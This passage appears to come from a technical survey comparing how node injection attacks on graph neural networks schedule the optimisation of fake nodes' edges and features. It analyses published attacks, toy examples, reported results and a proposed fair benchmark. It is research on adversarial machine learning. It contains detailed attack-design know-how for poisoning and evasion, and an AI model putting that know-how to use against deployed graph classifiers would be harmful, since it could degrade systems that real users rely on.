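An attacker with separate methods for choosing edges and features still has to decide how to combine them. One-pass optimisation fixes the edges, then optimises only the features. Joint optimisation changes both at once, using gradients from the same graph. Alternating optimisation switches between the two, so it can revise an edge after the features have changed.

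### The three schedules

Let $E$ be the fake nodes' edges (the blocks $B$ and $C$) and $X$ their features. In the pseudocode, `train(E, X)` trains a surrogate on the graph, including the current fake nodes, and returns the weights. Only a poisoning attack needs the lines marked with an asterisk. An evasion attacker trains the surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps those weights throughout.

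```
ONE-PASS
choose starting values for E and X
repeat K times:
  * θ ← train(E, X)
    E ← adjacency_step(E, X, θ)
repeat K times:
  * θ ← train(E, X)
    X ← feature_step(E, X, θ)

JOINT
choose starting values for E and X
repeat K times:
  * θ ← train(E, X)
    g_E, g_X ← gradients of the attack loss at (E, X, θ)
    E ← project(E − η_E g_E)
    X ← clip(X − η_X g_X)
round E to whole edges

ALTERNATING
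choose starting values for E and X
repeat R times:
    repeat K times:
      * θ ← train(E, X)
        E ← adjacency_step(E, X, θ)
    repeat K times:
      * θ ← train(E, X)
        X ← feature_step(E, X, θ)
```

If the attacker differentiates through training, as Zügner and Günnemann do, every gradient here is a hypergradient. If the adjacency step uses fractional edges, the attacker must also round them, and can do so at the end of each edge loop.

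Alternating with $R=1$ is one-pass optimisation. When $K=1$, it is nearly a joint update, except that the feature step uses the new edges and the attacker retrains the surrogate in between.

Alternating takes the most computation of any poisoning schedule if the attacker retrains the surrogate for every update. With $R=5$ and $K=20$, it makes 100 edge updates and 100 feature updates, which takes 200 retrainings. A joint attack makes the same updates with 100 retrainings, because one backward pass through the training run gives both gradients. An alternating attacker can instead retrain once per inner loop, which takes only ten retrainings, but most steps then use weights trained on an out-of-date graph.

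The main argument for a single pass is that it needs fewer resources, such as queries. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an evasion attacker who has no surrogate and learns only by querying the victim. They call alternating a "notorious bi-level optimization problem" and consider it too hard to solve with limited queries. Their attack, QUGIA, links each fake node to a target and some of the target's neighbours. It then copies the target's features and searches for a fixed number of entries to push to the far end of the permitted range.

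QUGIA adds its fake nodes one at a time, designing each on a graph that already contains the earlier ones. At the end, it returns to the edges once and uses any leftover edge budget on the nodes closest to changing class. The distinction between one pass and many is therefore less clear in practice than in the pseudocode.

### AGIA and MetaGIA

Chen and colleagues developed two alternating attacks, AGIA and MetaGIA. They observe that most earlier attacks optimise the edges and the features separately, each on the assumption that the other will then do as much harm as possible. That assumption fails in their attacks because the loss includes a penalty for making neighbours too dissimilar, so the feature step may stop before it reaches the greatest harm. They therefore nest one problem inside the other:

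$$X^*=\arg\min_X\ \mathcal{L}_X(E^*,X)\qquad\text{where}\qquad E^*=\arg\min_E\ \mathcal{L}_E(E,X).$$

$\mathcal{L}_X$ and $\mathcal{L}_E$ are versions of the attack loss with different penalties. The formula puts the edge problem inside the feature problem, whereas the detailed derivation of MetaGIA does the reverse. The order would make no difference if the two losses were identical, but they differ in the experiments. The edge loss omits the penalty for dissimilar neighbours and adds a term that pushes each fake node's total edge weight towards its budget of $b$ edges.

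MetaGIA estimates how the loss would change if the attacker altered an edge and then optimised the features again. It runs a series of feature updates and differentiates through them, as Metattack does with a training run, except that the updates change the fake nodes' features instead of the model's weights. The full calculation takes too long, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation.

Approximating the edge gradient is much safer here than in Metattack, because once the features are optimal, a small change to an edge has no first-order effect on the attack objective through them. This also holds for features at a bound, since a small change to an edge normally leaves them there. Differentiating through the feature loop is useful mainly when the attacker stops that loop early.

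AGIA does without them. It starts from random edges and repeats the following round:

1. Give the fake nodes new random features.
2. Improve the features by gradient steps with the edges fixed, clipping them to the permitted range.
3. Improve fractional edge weights by gradient steps with the features fixed, clipping them to between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the $b$ heaviest edges of each fake node.

The surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout, so AGIA is an evasion attack. To use it for poisoning, an attacker would have to add the asterisked lines.

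Each round discards the old features, so only the edges carry progress from one round to the next. The published algorithm also ends with the edge loop, which means AGIA optimised the final features for earlier edges. One more feature loop would correct this. Chen and colleagues found that Adam worked better than plain projected gradient descent, and they suggest that Adam's momentum helps the attack escape poor local solutions.

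The two attacks differ most in how often they run the feature loop, which takes up to 500 steps. On Cora the budget is 60 fake nodes with 20 edges each. If MetaGIA chose these 1,200 edges one at a time, it would need 1,200 feature loops and up to 600,000 feature steps. To save time, it changes edges in batches of 20 and stops after one batch for every six fake nodes, which is ten batches on Cora. AGIA runs one feature loop per round, however many edges it has to choose.

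### LiSA

In *LiSA*, Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka (2025) alternate the two steps in an attack that also retrains its surrogates. They doubt that real users would accept links from fake accounts, so their fake nodes start as a small group with no links to the real graph. The attacker designs the group so that the network's link recommender suggests connecting it to the target. Once the link exists, the fake nodes can change how a GNN classifies the target.

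The attack needs two surrogates, one to predict which links the recommender will suggest and one to classify nodes. In the inner loop, the attacker trains both on the current graph. In the outer loop, the attacker alternates between the fake nodes' features and the edges among them, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}}.$$

The classification term pushes the target towards the class the surrogate scores second highest. The link term rewards predicted links between the target and the fake group. The two terms conflict because a recommender tends to link similar nodes, while misclassification is easier when the fake nodes differ from the target.

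The feature step is ordinary gradient descent on this loss. The edge step ranks all possible edges within the group by a weighted sum of the two gradients. To keep the number of edges constant, it then adds the missing edges with the lowest values and removes the same number of existing edges with the highest.

Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka say that alternating is necessary because changing an edge can greatly alter the nodes' representations, and that it helps the attack converge, but they offer no proof. LiSA also isn't a demanding test of any update schedule, because it uses only five fake nodes per target, which allow ten possible edges among them. An attacker could try all 1,024 sets of edges and optimise the features for each, at least with the surrogates' weights fixed.

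### Edges and features multiply each other

Alternating suits this problem partly because the linearised GNN multiplies a fake node's features by a path weight set by the edges. The fake node contributes $s_{vf}\,x_f^\top w_c$ to a real node's score, where $s_{vf}$ is the path weight and $x_f$ is the fake node's feature vector.

The smallest version of the problem has one edge weight $a$ between 0 and 1, one feature $x$ between −1 and 1, and damage equal to $ax$. The attacker does best at $a=x=1$. The slope with respect to $a$ is $x$, and the slope with respect to $x$ is $a$, so each variable moves slowly while the other is close to 0.

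Suppose the attack starts at $a=x=0.1$. Each joint gradient step of size 0.5 multiplies both variables by 1.5, so the variables reach 0.76 after five updates and hit the limit of 1 on the sixth. An alternating attacker can instead solve each subproblem exactly. With $x=0.1$ the best edge weight is 1, and with $a=1$ the best feature value is 1, so the attack finishes after two updates.

| Method, starting at (0.1, 0.1) | Updates needed |
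|---|---|
| Joint, step size 0.5 | 6 |
| Alternating, one gradient step at a time, step size 0.5 | 10 (5 of each kind) |
| Alternating, each subproblem solved exactly | 2 |
| Joint, step size 9 | 1 |

The second row isolates the benefit of using the other variable's latest value, which shortens the attack from six rounds to five. However, each round takes two gradient calculations instead of one, so the total number of calculations rises. Almost all the advantage of exact alternation comes from solving each subproblem fully. That advantage also depends on the joint attack's step size, since a joint update with a step size of 9 reaches the maximum immediately.

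Alternating has an advantage in a real attack because the feature subproblem can be very easy to solve. With a linear surrogate, fixed weights and fixed rival classes, the attacker can read the best features directly from the slopes of the margin loss, without choosing a step size or making a series of small updates.

The edge subproblem has no such simple solution. Each new edge changes the degrees in the GCN formula, and a fake node with two edges also links two real nodes by a path whose strength depends on the product of the two edge weights. If the surrogate is nonlinear, the simple rule for features no longer holds either. In poisoning, a solution is exact only for the current model weights, and retraining may make a different one better. An attacker who retrains often therefore gains less from solving each subproblem fully.

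### Starting points and the order of the steps

At $a=x=0$, both slopes are zero, so neither schedule can change either variable. This corresponds to a fake node with no edges and no words. A related problem is that unconnected fake nodes receive no gradient. *HeTa* (2025), an attack on graphs with several types of relation, avoids this by initially linking each fake node to all the candidate nodes.

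A bad starting point can also make alternating fail when a joint update would succeed. Suppose the attack begins at $a=0.1$ and $x=-0.05$. Because $x$ is negative, the link weakens the attack, so an exact edge step sets $a$ to 0. The slope with respect to $x$ is then zero, so the feature step cannot improve $x$ and the attack ends with no damage.

Joint steps of size 0.5 from the same point lower $a$ slightly while they raise $x$, and reach the maximum after ten updates. Alternating also succeeds if it begins with the features, because the best value of $x$ is 1 even when the positive edge weight is small.

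AGIA updates the features first in each round, so they can improve before the attack evaluates the edges. The term that pushes each fake node towards its full edge budget also makes the edge step less likely to remove every edge. Attackers who update the edges first can get similar protection by requiring every fake node to keep at least one edge.

### Different solvers and step sizes

Edges and features need different update rules because edges are discrete and features are usually continuous. Chen and colleagues cite this difference as their reason for using separate penalty weights.

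However, features and edges can follow different update rules and still be updated together. In their joint attack on unlearning, Zhang and colleagues use one learning rate for the features and another for the edge variables. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) does something similar to generate attacks for training a more robust model. Its method, JointPGD, alters existing nodes instead of adding fake ones. It uses a single gradient calculation to move every feature by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient's sign and every edge variable in proportion to its gradient. It then clips the features, sets all but the largest edge variables to zero, and repeats. It samples whole edges only at the end.

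A stronger reason to alternate is that the features can adapt to edges that will exist in the final graph. Suppose a fake paper is allowed one link, and its fractional edge weights are 0.4 to P and 0.3 each to S and T. P is in class 1, so class 2 words would work better against it, while S and T are in class 2, so class 1 words would work better against them. If the three papers are otherwise alike, the combined gradient favours class 1 words by 0.6 to 0.4. But if the run ends here, rounding keeps only the link to P, and the fake paper's class 1 words then support P's correct classification.

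More iterations would probably have moved the edge weight from P to S and T, but attackers do not always run an attack to convergence. The unlearning attack rounds the edges after the last feature update, so the features cannot adjust to the rounded edges. An alternating attacker who rounds the edges before each feature loop avoids this mismatch. A joint attacker can get most of this benefit by adding one feature loop after the final rounding.

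Alternating also lets the attacker combine methods that have no common gradient. The attacker can choose edges by exact testing, TDGIA's vulnerability score or reinforcement learning, and still optimise the features by gradient descent.

### How alternating gets stuck

The dependence between edges and features also hinders alternating, because an improvement may require changing both at once. Suppose a fake paper has one link, either to a single class 1 paper or to a paper through which it reaches three class 2 papers. Its words can be typical of class 1 or of class 2. The table shows how many papers the model misclassifies for each combination.

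| | Class 2 words | Class 1 words |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the class 1 paper | 1 | 0 |
| Link to the class 2 group | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the attack starts with the injected node linked to the class 1 paper and given class 2 words, which scores 1. Changing only the link or only the words lowers the score to 0, so the edge step keeps the link and the feature step keeps the words. Alternating therefore never finds the combination that scores 3, even though each step makes the best choice available to it. A search over pairs of links and words finds it by checking four cases.

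Drawing new random features, as AGIA does, does not solve this problem. While the link leads to the class 1 paper, the feature loop returns to class 2 words wherever it starts, and the edge loop then leaves the link in place. Restarting the edges does help. An edge-first attack that starts from one of the four combinations at random reaches 3 half the time, so five independent restarts would have a 97% chance of reaching it at least once.

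A joint gradient update gets stuck at the same place. Let $a$ be the probability of linking to the group and $x$ the probability of using class 1 words. The expected score is

$$(1-a)(1-x)+3ax,$$

with slopes of $4x-1$ for $a$ and $4a-1$ for $x$. At $a=x=0$ both slopes are −1, so the gradient points away from the better combination.

Fractional starting points give the joint update a modest advantage. With small steps, it reaches 3 whenever $a+x$ starts above 0.5, which is true of 87.5% of possible starting points. Exact alternation that begins with the edges reaches 3 only if $x$ starts above 0.25, which is true of 75% of them. Solving the edge subproblem exactly is fast, but it commits the attack to whichever link suits the current features, even though those features may still change.

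### The case for joint modelling

Tao and colleagues call this dependence the coupling effect and base two single-node attacks on it, OPTI and G-NIA. A GNN spreads the fake node's features along its edges, so how useful each is to the attacker depends on the other. The two attacks handle this dependence in different ways.

OPTI is a joint update, as in the pseudocode. It treats the fake node's features and edge scores as free variables, runs the surrogate on the resulting graph, and optimises both against the same margin loss until they converge. The Gumbel noise makes it try different edges, which may help it leave a poor combination of edges and features. However, it does not check every combination, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

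G-NIA is the version that scores possible edges with a trained neural network. A second network produces the fake node's features from a representation of the target, its current class and the most likely wrong class, and passes them to the edge network. During training, the gradient of the attack loss flows back through the edge network to the feature network, which learns to produce features for which the edge network can find good links.

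Once its networks are trained, G-NIA attacks in one pass, choosing the features first and the edges second. In the example above, the feature network would have to pick class 1 words before any link exists. It could learn to do so from other targets on which that combination had worked. An alternating attack that starts afresh for each target doesn't learn from other targets.

Tao and colleagues tested this design by replacing the fake node's representation in the edge network's input with zeros, which made the attack much weaker. The experiment shows that the edges should depend on the features, but it is not evidence against alternating, because each edge step in an alternating attack also depends on the current features.

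The coupling argument is weakest for a single target, because the best features against a linearised GNN then do not depend on the edges. Most of Tao and colleagues' experiments use a single target, but they also tested groups of three, where the dependence can matter more.

Later attacks share information between edges and features in other ways. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses separate encoders for features and edges, and combines their intermediate results before choosing either. Its choice of features can therefore depend on information about the edges, unlike G-NIA's.

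*GRAPHTEXTACK* comes closest to searching over pairs. Each candidate in its evolutionary search is a set of edges and a class from which to draw the fake node's features. The attack ranks the candidates, keeps the best, and creates new ones by combining the edges of two parents and taking the class from one of them. Random mutations can change the edges, the class or both, so a single mutation could move from the combination worth 1 to the one worth 3.

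Combining parents would be less useful in that example. The two mismatched candidates could together produce the best pair, but both score 0, so the selection step would probably discard them before they could be combined. A varied starting population would help more. If the attack drew ten candidates at random from the four combinations, there would be a 94% chance of including the best one.

Trying every combination of links and features is possible only for very small attacks. A fake paper added to Cora with one link and a choice of seven class profiles has 18,956 combinations, and with five links it has about eight quadrillion. Evolutionary search examines only a tiny fraction of these. *GRAPHTEXTACK* does not retrain the victim for each candidate, so it has to rank candidates by an indirect measure that combines the change in the victim's confidence near the fake node with that node's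 centrality in the graph.

### What convergence theory guarantees

Alternating is a block coordinate method, with the edges as one block of variables and the features as the other. If both steps minimise the same loss and solve their subproblems exactly, the loss never rises. When there are finitely many possible edges and word choices, it can fall only finitely many times, so the attack must stop at a combination that no change to the edges alone or the features alone can improve. The combination worth 1 in the example meets this condition, so the guarantee does not rule out a poor result.

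For fractional edges and continuous features, the standard convergence result for alternating requires a smooth loss and a convex set of permitted values for each block, so that any weighted average of two permitted values is also permitted. With two blocks and exact minimisation, every limit point of the iterates is then stationary, meaning that no small permitted change improves the loss to first order. Some stationary points, such as $a=x=0$, do no damage. Joint projected gradient descent has a similar guarantee if its steps are small enough, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer alternating or to expect it to be faster.

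In experiments on ordinary graph learning, neither method is consistently better either. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) compared alternating and joint updates of a model's feature-based and structure-based parts on six datasets. On homophilous graphs, where linked nodes tend to be similar, the results were close, and the joint update was slightly more accurate on Cora. On graphs where linked nodes tend to differ, alternating gave more consistent results. Alternating might therefore suit attackers, who often link dissimilar nodes on purpose, but attacking a model is a very different problem from training one to classify well.

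Practical attacks break the conditions of the theory. Edges that are either present or absent do not form a convex set, and rounding can raise the loss after a successful edge step. Greedy edge selection does not solve its subproblem exactly. In AGIA, the two steps minimise different losses, and drawing new random features discards part of the previous round's progress, so the attack can get worse from one round to the next.

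Poisoning adds another difficulty, because retraining changes the loss between steps. Suppose an attacker chooses a data point $p$ of either −1 or 1 and wants the model's single weight $\theta$ to be as far from $p$ as possible, but the victim's training sets $\theta=p$. If the attacker treats the weight as fixed, switching the sign of $p$ always seems to help. Retraining then moves the weight to the new $p$, the attacker switches again, and this can continue forever without doing any damage. An attacker who compared both choices after retraining would find that the distance is zero either way.

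The attacker can restore part of the guarantee by keeping the best combination found so far. After each pass through the two steps, the attacker rounds the edges, retrains the surrogate and measures the attack loss. This takes at most one extra training run per pass and ensures that the final attack is no worse on the surrogate than any earlier one the attacker measured. It does not help the attacker find a better combination, which still requires restarts or some way to change edges and features together.

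## What comparisons of alternating, joint and one-pass attacks have found

To isolate the effect of the schedule, researchers would have to run the same poisoning attack with alternating updates to edges and features and again with joint ones, keeping the budget, loss and surrogate the same. The papers that introduced the alternating attacks AGIA, MetaGIA and LiSA report no such experiment, and neither do those that introduced the joint attacks OPTI and JointPGD. The claim that alternating works better therefore rests on comparisons between attacks that also differ in other ways.

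### AGIA and MetaGIA against one-pass attacks

Chen and colleagues compared AGIA and MetaGIA with three one-pass attacks. The attack they call PGD links the fake nodes at random and then optimises only their features. TDGIA and ATDGIA choose the edges with a vulnerability score before optimising the features. Chen and colleagues designed all five attacks against a three-layer GCN and tested them on 38 models, from ordinary GNNs to heavily defended ones.

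The table gives these models' average accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The figure before each arrow is for the plain attack, and the figure after it is for a version that penalises making fake nodes unlike their neighbours. Computers is a network of products that people buy together.

| Attack | Schedule | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
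| None | – | 84.74 | 74.10 | 92.25 | 70.44 |
| PGD, random edges | One-pass | 61.09 → 56.63 | 54.08 → 48.12 | 61.75 → 59.16 | 54.23 → 45.05 |
| TDGIA | One-pass | 66.86 → 65.22 | 52.45 → 46.61 | 66.79 → 65.46 | 49.73 → 49.54 |
| ATDGIA | One-pass | 61.14 → 58.13 | 49.46 → 43.41 | 65.07 → 63.31 | 46.53 → 44.40 |
| MetaGIA | Alternating | 60.56 → 58.51 | 53.72 → 47.44 | 61.75 → 60.29 | 53.69 → 48.48 |
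| AGIA | Alternating | 60.10 → 53.79 | 54.55 → 48.30 | 60.66 → 58.71 | 48.86 → 48.86 |

Without the penalty, AGIA is the strongest attack on Cora, where it lowers accuracy by 24.6 points. PGD, which places edges at random and optimises only the features, lowers it by 23.7. AGIA beats PGD by more than five points on ogbn-arxiv but does slightly worse than PGD on Citeseer. ATDGIA, a one-pass attack, is the strongest on both ogbn-arxiv and Citeseer.

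PGD never changes its edges, so it is not a joint method. AGIA optimises the edges and then returns to the features, so comparing it with PGD can't show how much each of these two differences contributes. Separating them would require an attack that optimises the edges once with AGIA's method and then optimises the features. TDGIA can't serve as that attack because it chooses edges by a different rule and uses its own loss for the features.

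AGIA also does far more computation than PGD, because it repeats the feature loop in every round and PGD runs it only once. An attacker could use that time to run PGD from many random sets of edges and keep the best result on the surrogate. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and on Cora it might well close a one-point gap. They averaged ten evaluations on each of these four graphs but did not report the variance, so it is unclear whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

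All of this is evasion, so the results don't show how either schedule copes when retraining changes the loss between steps.

The results on Computers and ogbn-arxiv, the two larger graphs in the table, are also harder to interpret because AGIA and MetaGIA ran in SeqGIA's batches, each with at most a fifth of the fake nodes. The attack never revises a finished batch, so it cannot adjust the early nodes to suit later ones. These runs alternate within each batch but make only one pass over the batches.

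The paper's attack labels are also inconsistent between the summary table and the detailed results for three large graphs, ogbn-arxiv, Aminer and Reddit. Figures listed under TDGIA in the summary table appear under AGIA in the detailed results, and those listed under AGIA appear under ATDGIA. The ranking of these three attacks on these graphs is therefore uncertain. The labels for PGD and MetaGIA do match on ogbn-arxiv, where MetaGIA's lead over random edges is only half a point.

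### The order reverses with the homophily penalty

Chen and colleagues proposed alternating specifically for attacks with the penalty, so its advantage should be clearest in those attacks. This holds for AGIA on Cora, where the penalty increases its lead over PGD from 1.0 to 2.8 points. On ogbn-arxiv, however, PGD becomes the stronger attack, because the penalty lowers accuracy under PGD from 54.23% to 45.05% while accuracy under AGIA stays at 48.86%.

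One of AGIA's two identical averages may be a copying error, because the penalty changed every other average in the table and changed AGIA's results against individual models on ogbn-arxiv by several points. The reversal doesn't depend on AGIA's average, though, because MetaGIA also goes from slightly ahead of PGD on ogbn-arxiv to 3.4 points behind, and it falls behind on Cora as well.

Chen and colleagues also ran targeted attacks against 800 chosen nodes on each of four graphs. Adding the four graphs in the table gives eight comparisons with PGD's random edges. With the penalty, AGIA beats PGD in four of them and MetaGIA also beats it in four, though not the same four. Without the penalty, each beats PGD in six.

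The difference varies in both size and direction. In the targeted attacks without the penalty, MetaGIA lowered average accuracy on ogbn-arxiv to 28.8%, compared with 36.7% for PGD. On Aminer, an academic network with about 660,000 nodes, PGD lowered it further than MetaGIA, to 26.1% compared with 32.8%.

Two further graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, are heterophilous, meaning linked nodes tend to have different labels. Without the penalty, PGD was stronger than both alternating attacks on both graphs, though its lead on Squirrel was less than a percentage point. With the penalty, AGIA was stronger than PGD on Chameleon, where accuracy was 32.0% under AGIA and 38.0% under PGD.

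Tuning may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for PGD, then used the same weight in the feature steps of AGIA and MetaGIA. They also chose MetaGIA's batch updates because these worked best on Cora, and kept them for the other graphs. An alternating attack tuned separately might have done better on ogbn-arxiv. The evidence doesn't consistently favour alternating optimisation, even for the objective that motivated it.

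### Optimising edges, features or both

The LiSA experiments test how much each kind of step contributes. With a GCN classifier, the full attack by Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka raised the share of misclassified targets from 18.7% to 48.6% on Cora and from 21.6% to 68.5% on PubMed.

Optimising only the edges, with random features, did not improve the attack. Optimising only the features achieved part of the effect, and the full attack did best on both graphs. The edge step therefore helped only when combined with the feature step, which is consistent with how a GNN multiplies edges and features together.

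Changing the edges alone probably had no effect because the fake nodes had random features. Such nodes are unlikely to resemble the target, so the link recommender is unlikely to suggest them. If no link forms between the fake nodes and the target, rearranging the edges within the fake group cannot affect the target's classification.

This is evidence for optimising both edges and features, but not for alternating between them, since a joint attack also optimises both. Even if LiSA were compared with a joint version, it would be a weak test of alternation, because it switches between edges and features at every iteration, which is nearly a joint update.

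In another LiSA experiment, on a network of photography products, enlarging the fake group from one node to five made it less likely to attract a link. When the target accepted only one recommended link, the larger group also caused fewer misclassifications. A perfect search should not do worse with more nodes, because it could leave the extra ones unused, so these results hint that LiSA's search is imperfect. Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka suggest that larger groups are harder to optimise, especially when both structure and features change. A joint search might have the same difficulty.

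Zhang, Jiang and Tang used JointPGD to attack models that classify molecules, and found that changing features and edges together can do more damage than changing either alone. They measured the models' performance by ROC-AUC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. For a fully fine-tuned model, the average score over seven datasets was 62.7 when the attack changed features, 64.4 when it changed edges, and 57.4 when it changed both. The joint attack had the full budget of each separate attack, so we would expect it to do more damage.

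In some cases, a joint attack using the gradients of both edges and features did less damage than an attack on features alone. On SIDER, a dataset of drug side effects, a model fine-tuned with BitFit scored 54.0 when the attack changed only features and 56.5 when it changed both. A perfect joint attack could have matched the lower score by leaving the edges unchanged. The joint attack may have been weakened by the final random draw of whole edges, or the edge updates may have led the features in a worse direction.

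### Joint and coordinated attacks against one-pass ones

OPTI has the strongest results of any joint injection attack. With one fake node and one edge per target, Tao and colleagues used it to make a GCN misclassify every target on Reddit and 98.6% of targets on ogbn-products, a network of products bought together. OPTI clearly beat AFGSM, the one-pass attack by Wang, Luo and colleagues, on both graphs and on Citeseer.

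This comparison exaggerates the benefit of joint updates because AFGSM was built for binary features, while Reddit and ogbn-products have continuous ones. To run AFGSM on these datasets, Tao and colleagues set every feature with a positive gradient to 1, which leaves most of the permitted range unused. OPTI took 1.17 seconds per target on Reddit, about 43 times as long as AFGSM.

Results for G-NIA, the trained-network version of OPTI, suggest that the type of feature matters more than the schedule. In attacks on groups of three targets, G-NIA caused 92.6% of the targets to be misclassified on Reddit, compared with 51.9% for AFGSM. On Citeseer, where the features are binary and AFGSM works as designed, the figures were 63.5% and 63.2%. G-NIA did slightly worse than AFGSM on Citeseer when the victim was a different kind of GNN from the surrogate.

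Choosing edges without using the fake node's features can greatly weaken an attack. When Tao and colleagues withheld those features from G-NIA's edge network, the misclassification rate on Reddit fell from 99.9% to 62%.

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, by Lan and Yuan, makes the strongest claim against separate steps. They argue that existing black-box attacks are weak under tight budgets because those attacks generate features and edges separately. Their attack, TIRBA, learns from the victim's prediction scores and shares information between its feature and edge components. They tested it on four citation networks and four kinds of GNN. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified.

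| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| TDGIA | 28.6 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 70.0 |
| PGD | 48.0 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 69.2 |
| G²A2C, reinforcement learning | 33.1 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

TIRBA beat every other attack in all 16 combinations of graph and model, by between 4 and 26 points. However, these results cannot support Lan and Yuan's explanation. Each attack could add only one node with one edge, and TIRBA always uses its first edge to link the fake node to the target. Its edge component selects only additional edges, so it had no effect in this experiment, and TIRBA's advantage must come from better features.

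Their ablation also supports this. The attack weakened most when they removed a mechanism that steers the fake node's features towards the average features of the target's second most likely class. Removing the component that combines feature and edge information also weakened the attack, but that component also supplies information about the target. Lan and Yuan tested larger edge budgets and found that the misclassification rate rose before levelling off. They did not test a version with separate steps at those budgets, where coordination could have mattered. Even TIRBA generates the features first, then chooses any further edges to suit them, without going back to revise the features.

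### A direct comparison outside attacks

*Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* compares the two schedules directly, but for training a classifier rather than an attack. They performed about equally well on homophilous graphs, and alternating was steadier on heterophilous ones. The heterophilous graphs (Wisconsin, Texas and Cornell) are small networks of university web pages, and most models in the study varied widely in accuracy on them between runs.

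The method trains two neural networks. One, the feature network, learns to compress and reconstruct each node's features without using the graph. The other, a GNN, learns to classify the nodes while keeping its internal representation close to the feature network's. In the alternating version, the feature network learns only from its reconstruction errors. In a joint version, the classification loss also changes the feature network, so misleading edges can corrupt it.

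Alternating changes the feature network's objective as well as the timing of its updates. This protects the features from a noisy graph, which plausibly explains the steadier results on heterophilous data. But fake nodes' features are useful to an attacker only if they respond to the edges.

The GNN also never influences the feature network in the alternating version, so one could train the feature network to completion, freeze it and then train the GNN, which would be one-pass optimisation. The paper's convergence proof uses this one-way dependence, treating the GNN's objective as stabilising once the feature network has converged. In an injection attack, the best edges depend on the features and vice versa, so neither the proof nor the accuracy results apply.

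### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test needs the same graph, budget, attack loss and surrogate for every schedule. Cora, with 27 fake nodes of five edges each, would be a reasonable start. Researchers would then train new victim models on each poisoned graph and measure their accuracy on the real test nodes.

The test should limit computation by counting training runs rather than updates, because a joint attack gets both an edge update and a feature update from each run. With a limit of 200 training runs and a new run before every update, the schedules would compare as follows.

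| Schedule | Edge updates | Feature updates |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass, random edges | 0 | 200 |
| One-pass, optimised edges | 100 | 100 |
| Alternating, 5 rounds of 20 updates each | 100 | 100 |
| Alternating after every update | 100 | 100 |
| Joint | 200 | 200 |

If alternating in longer rounds did better under this limit, it would have to be because solving each subproblem more fully outweighs having half as many updates. Comparing it with an attack that optimises the edges in one pass would show whether returning to the edges helps at all, which the comparison of AGIA with PGD cannot do.

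Retraining the surrogate before every update rather than once per loop affects alternating attacks more than joint ones, so the test should vary this choice separately. Every schedule should unroll the same number of training steps and draw the surrogate's starting weights in the same way.

All the schedules should start from the same sets of edges and features, because a poor start can trap one schedule and not another. AGIA draws new random features in each round, which acts as a partial restart. To test whether redrawing the features helps, researchers could run the alternating attack with and without it, and give the joint attack restarts as well.

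Every schedule should end with the same short round of feature optimisation on the rounded graph. Otherwise, a joint attack could do worse only because its features were optimised for fractional edges.

The joint attack needs separate step sizes for edges and features. Zhang, Jiang and Tang set JointPGD's edge step size to between 6,000 and 10,000 times its feature step size, partly because the attack updates features using the sign of their gradient and edges using the gradient itself. A joint attack with a single step size could lose for that reason alone. Each schedule should get the same choice of optimisers and the same number of tuning trials, on graphs or data splits that the final test does not use. Any penalty weight also needs tuning for each schedule.

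The differences may be small, so the test also needs enough runs. Suppose the gap between two schedules has a standard deviation of two percentage points across runs. Researchers would then need a little over 30 runs of each schedule, paired by starting point and data split, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the 5% significance level. With five schedules and 200 training runs per attack, that comes to about 32,000 training runs. Finding the best first edge on Cora by trial and error would take more than twice as many.

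A much smaller experiment could measure how often each schedule gets stuck. If one fake paper is added to Cora with a single link and a class profile, there are only 18,956 combinations of link and profile, so researchers could retrain the surrogate for every one. They would then know the best possible attack and could count how often each schedule finds it from a random start.

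## Measuring the attacker's gain on Cora, ogbn-arxiv and other graphs

Comparisons of attacks depend on how the researchers measured the damage. Two papers can both report the damage to a GCN on Cora after an attacker adds 5% more nodes, yet differ in the version of the graph, the number of training labels and the limits on the fake nodes.

### Cora, its variants and ogbn-arxiv

The table lists the citation networks that appear most often in work on poisoning.

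| Graph | Papers | Links | Classes | Features per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433, binary |
| Cora, largest connected part | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | 1,433, binary |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 2,879, continuous |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 500, continuous |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 128, continuous |

The standard split of Cora has 140 nodes (papers) for training, 500 for validation (choosing settings such as when to stop training) and 1,000 for testing. Many studies of attacks instead draw 10% of the nodes at random for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.

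Ogbn-arxiv belongs to the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large graphs with fixed splits. Its nodes are computer science papers labelled by subject area, and each paper's features are the average of the embeddings of the words in its title and abstract. The papers are split by date, with the 90,941 up to 2017 for training, the 29,799 from 2018 for validation, and the 48,603 later ones for testing. More than half the nodes therefore have training labels, compared with 5% in the standard split of Cora.

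The name "Cora" can refer to any of the first three rows. Fang and colleagues treat Cora and Cora-ML as separate datasets, and without an attack their GCN correctly classifies 83.6% of test nodes on Cora and 85.4% on Cora-ML. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* uses a version of Cora with the usual 2,708 papers but 6,632 links. *GRAPHTEXTACK* keeps the usual links but replaces the word features with embeddings from a language model, and its GCN reaches 80.0% accuracy.

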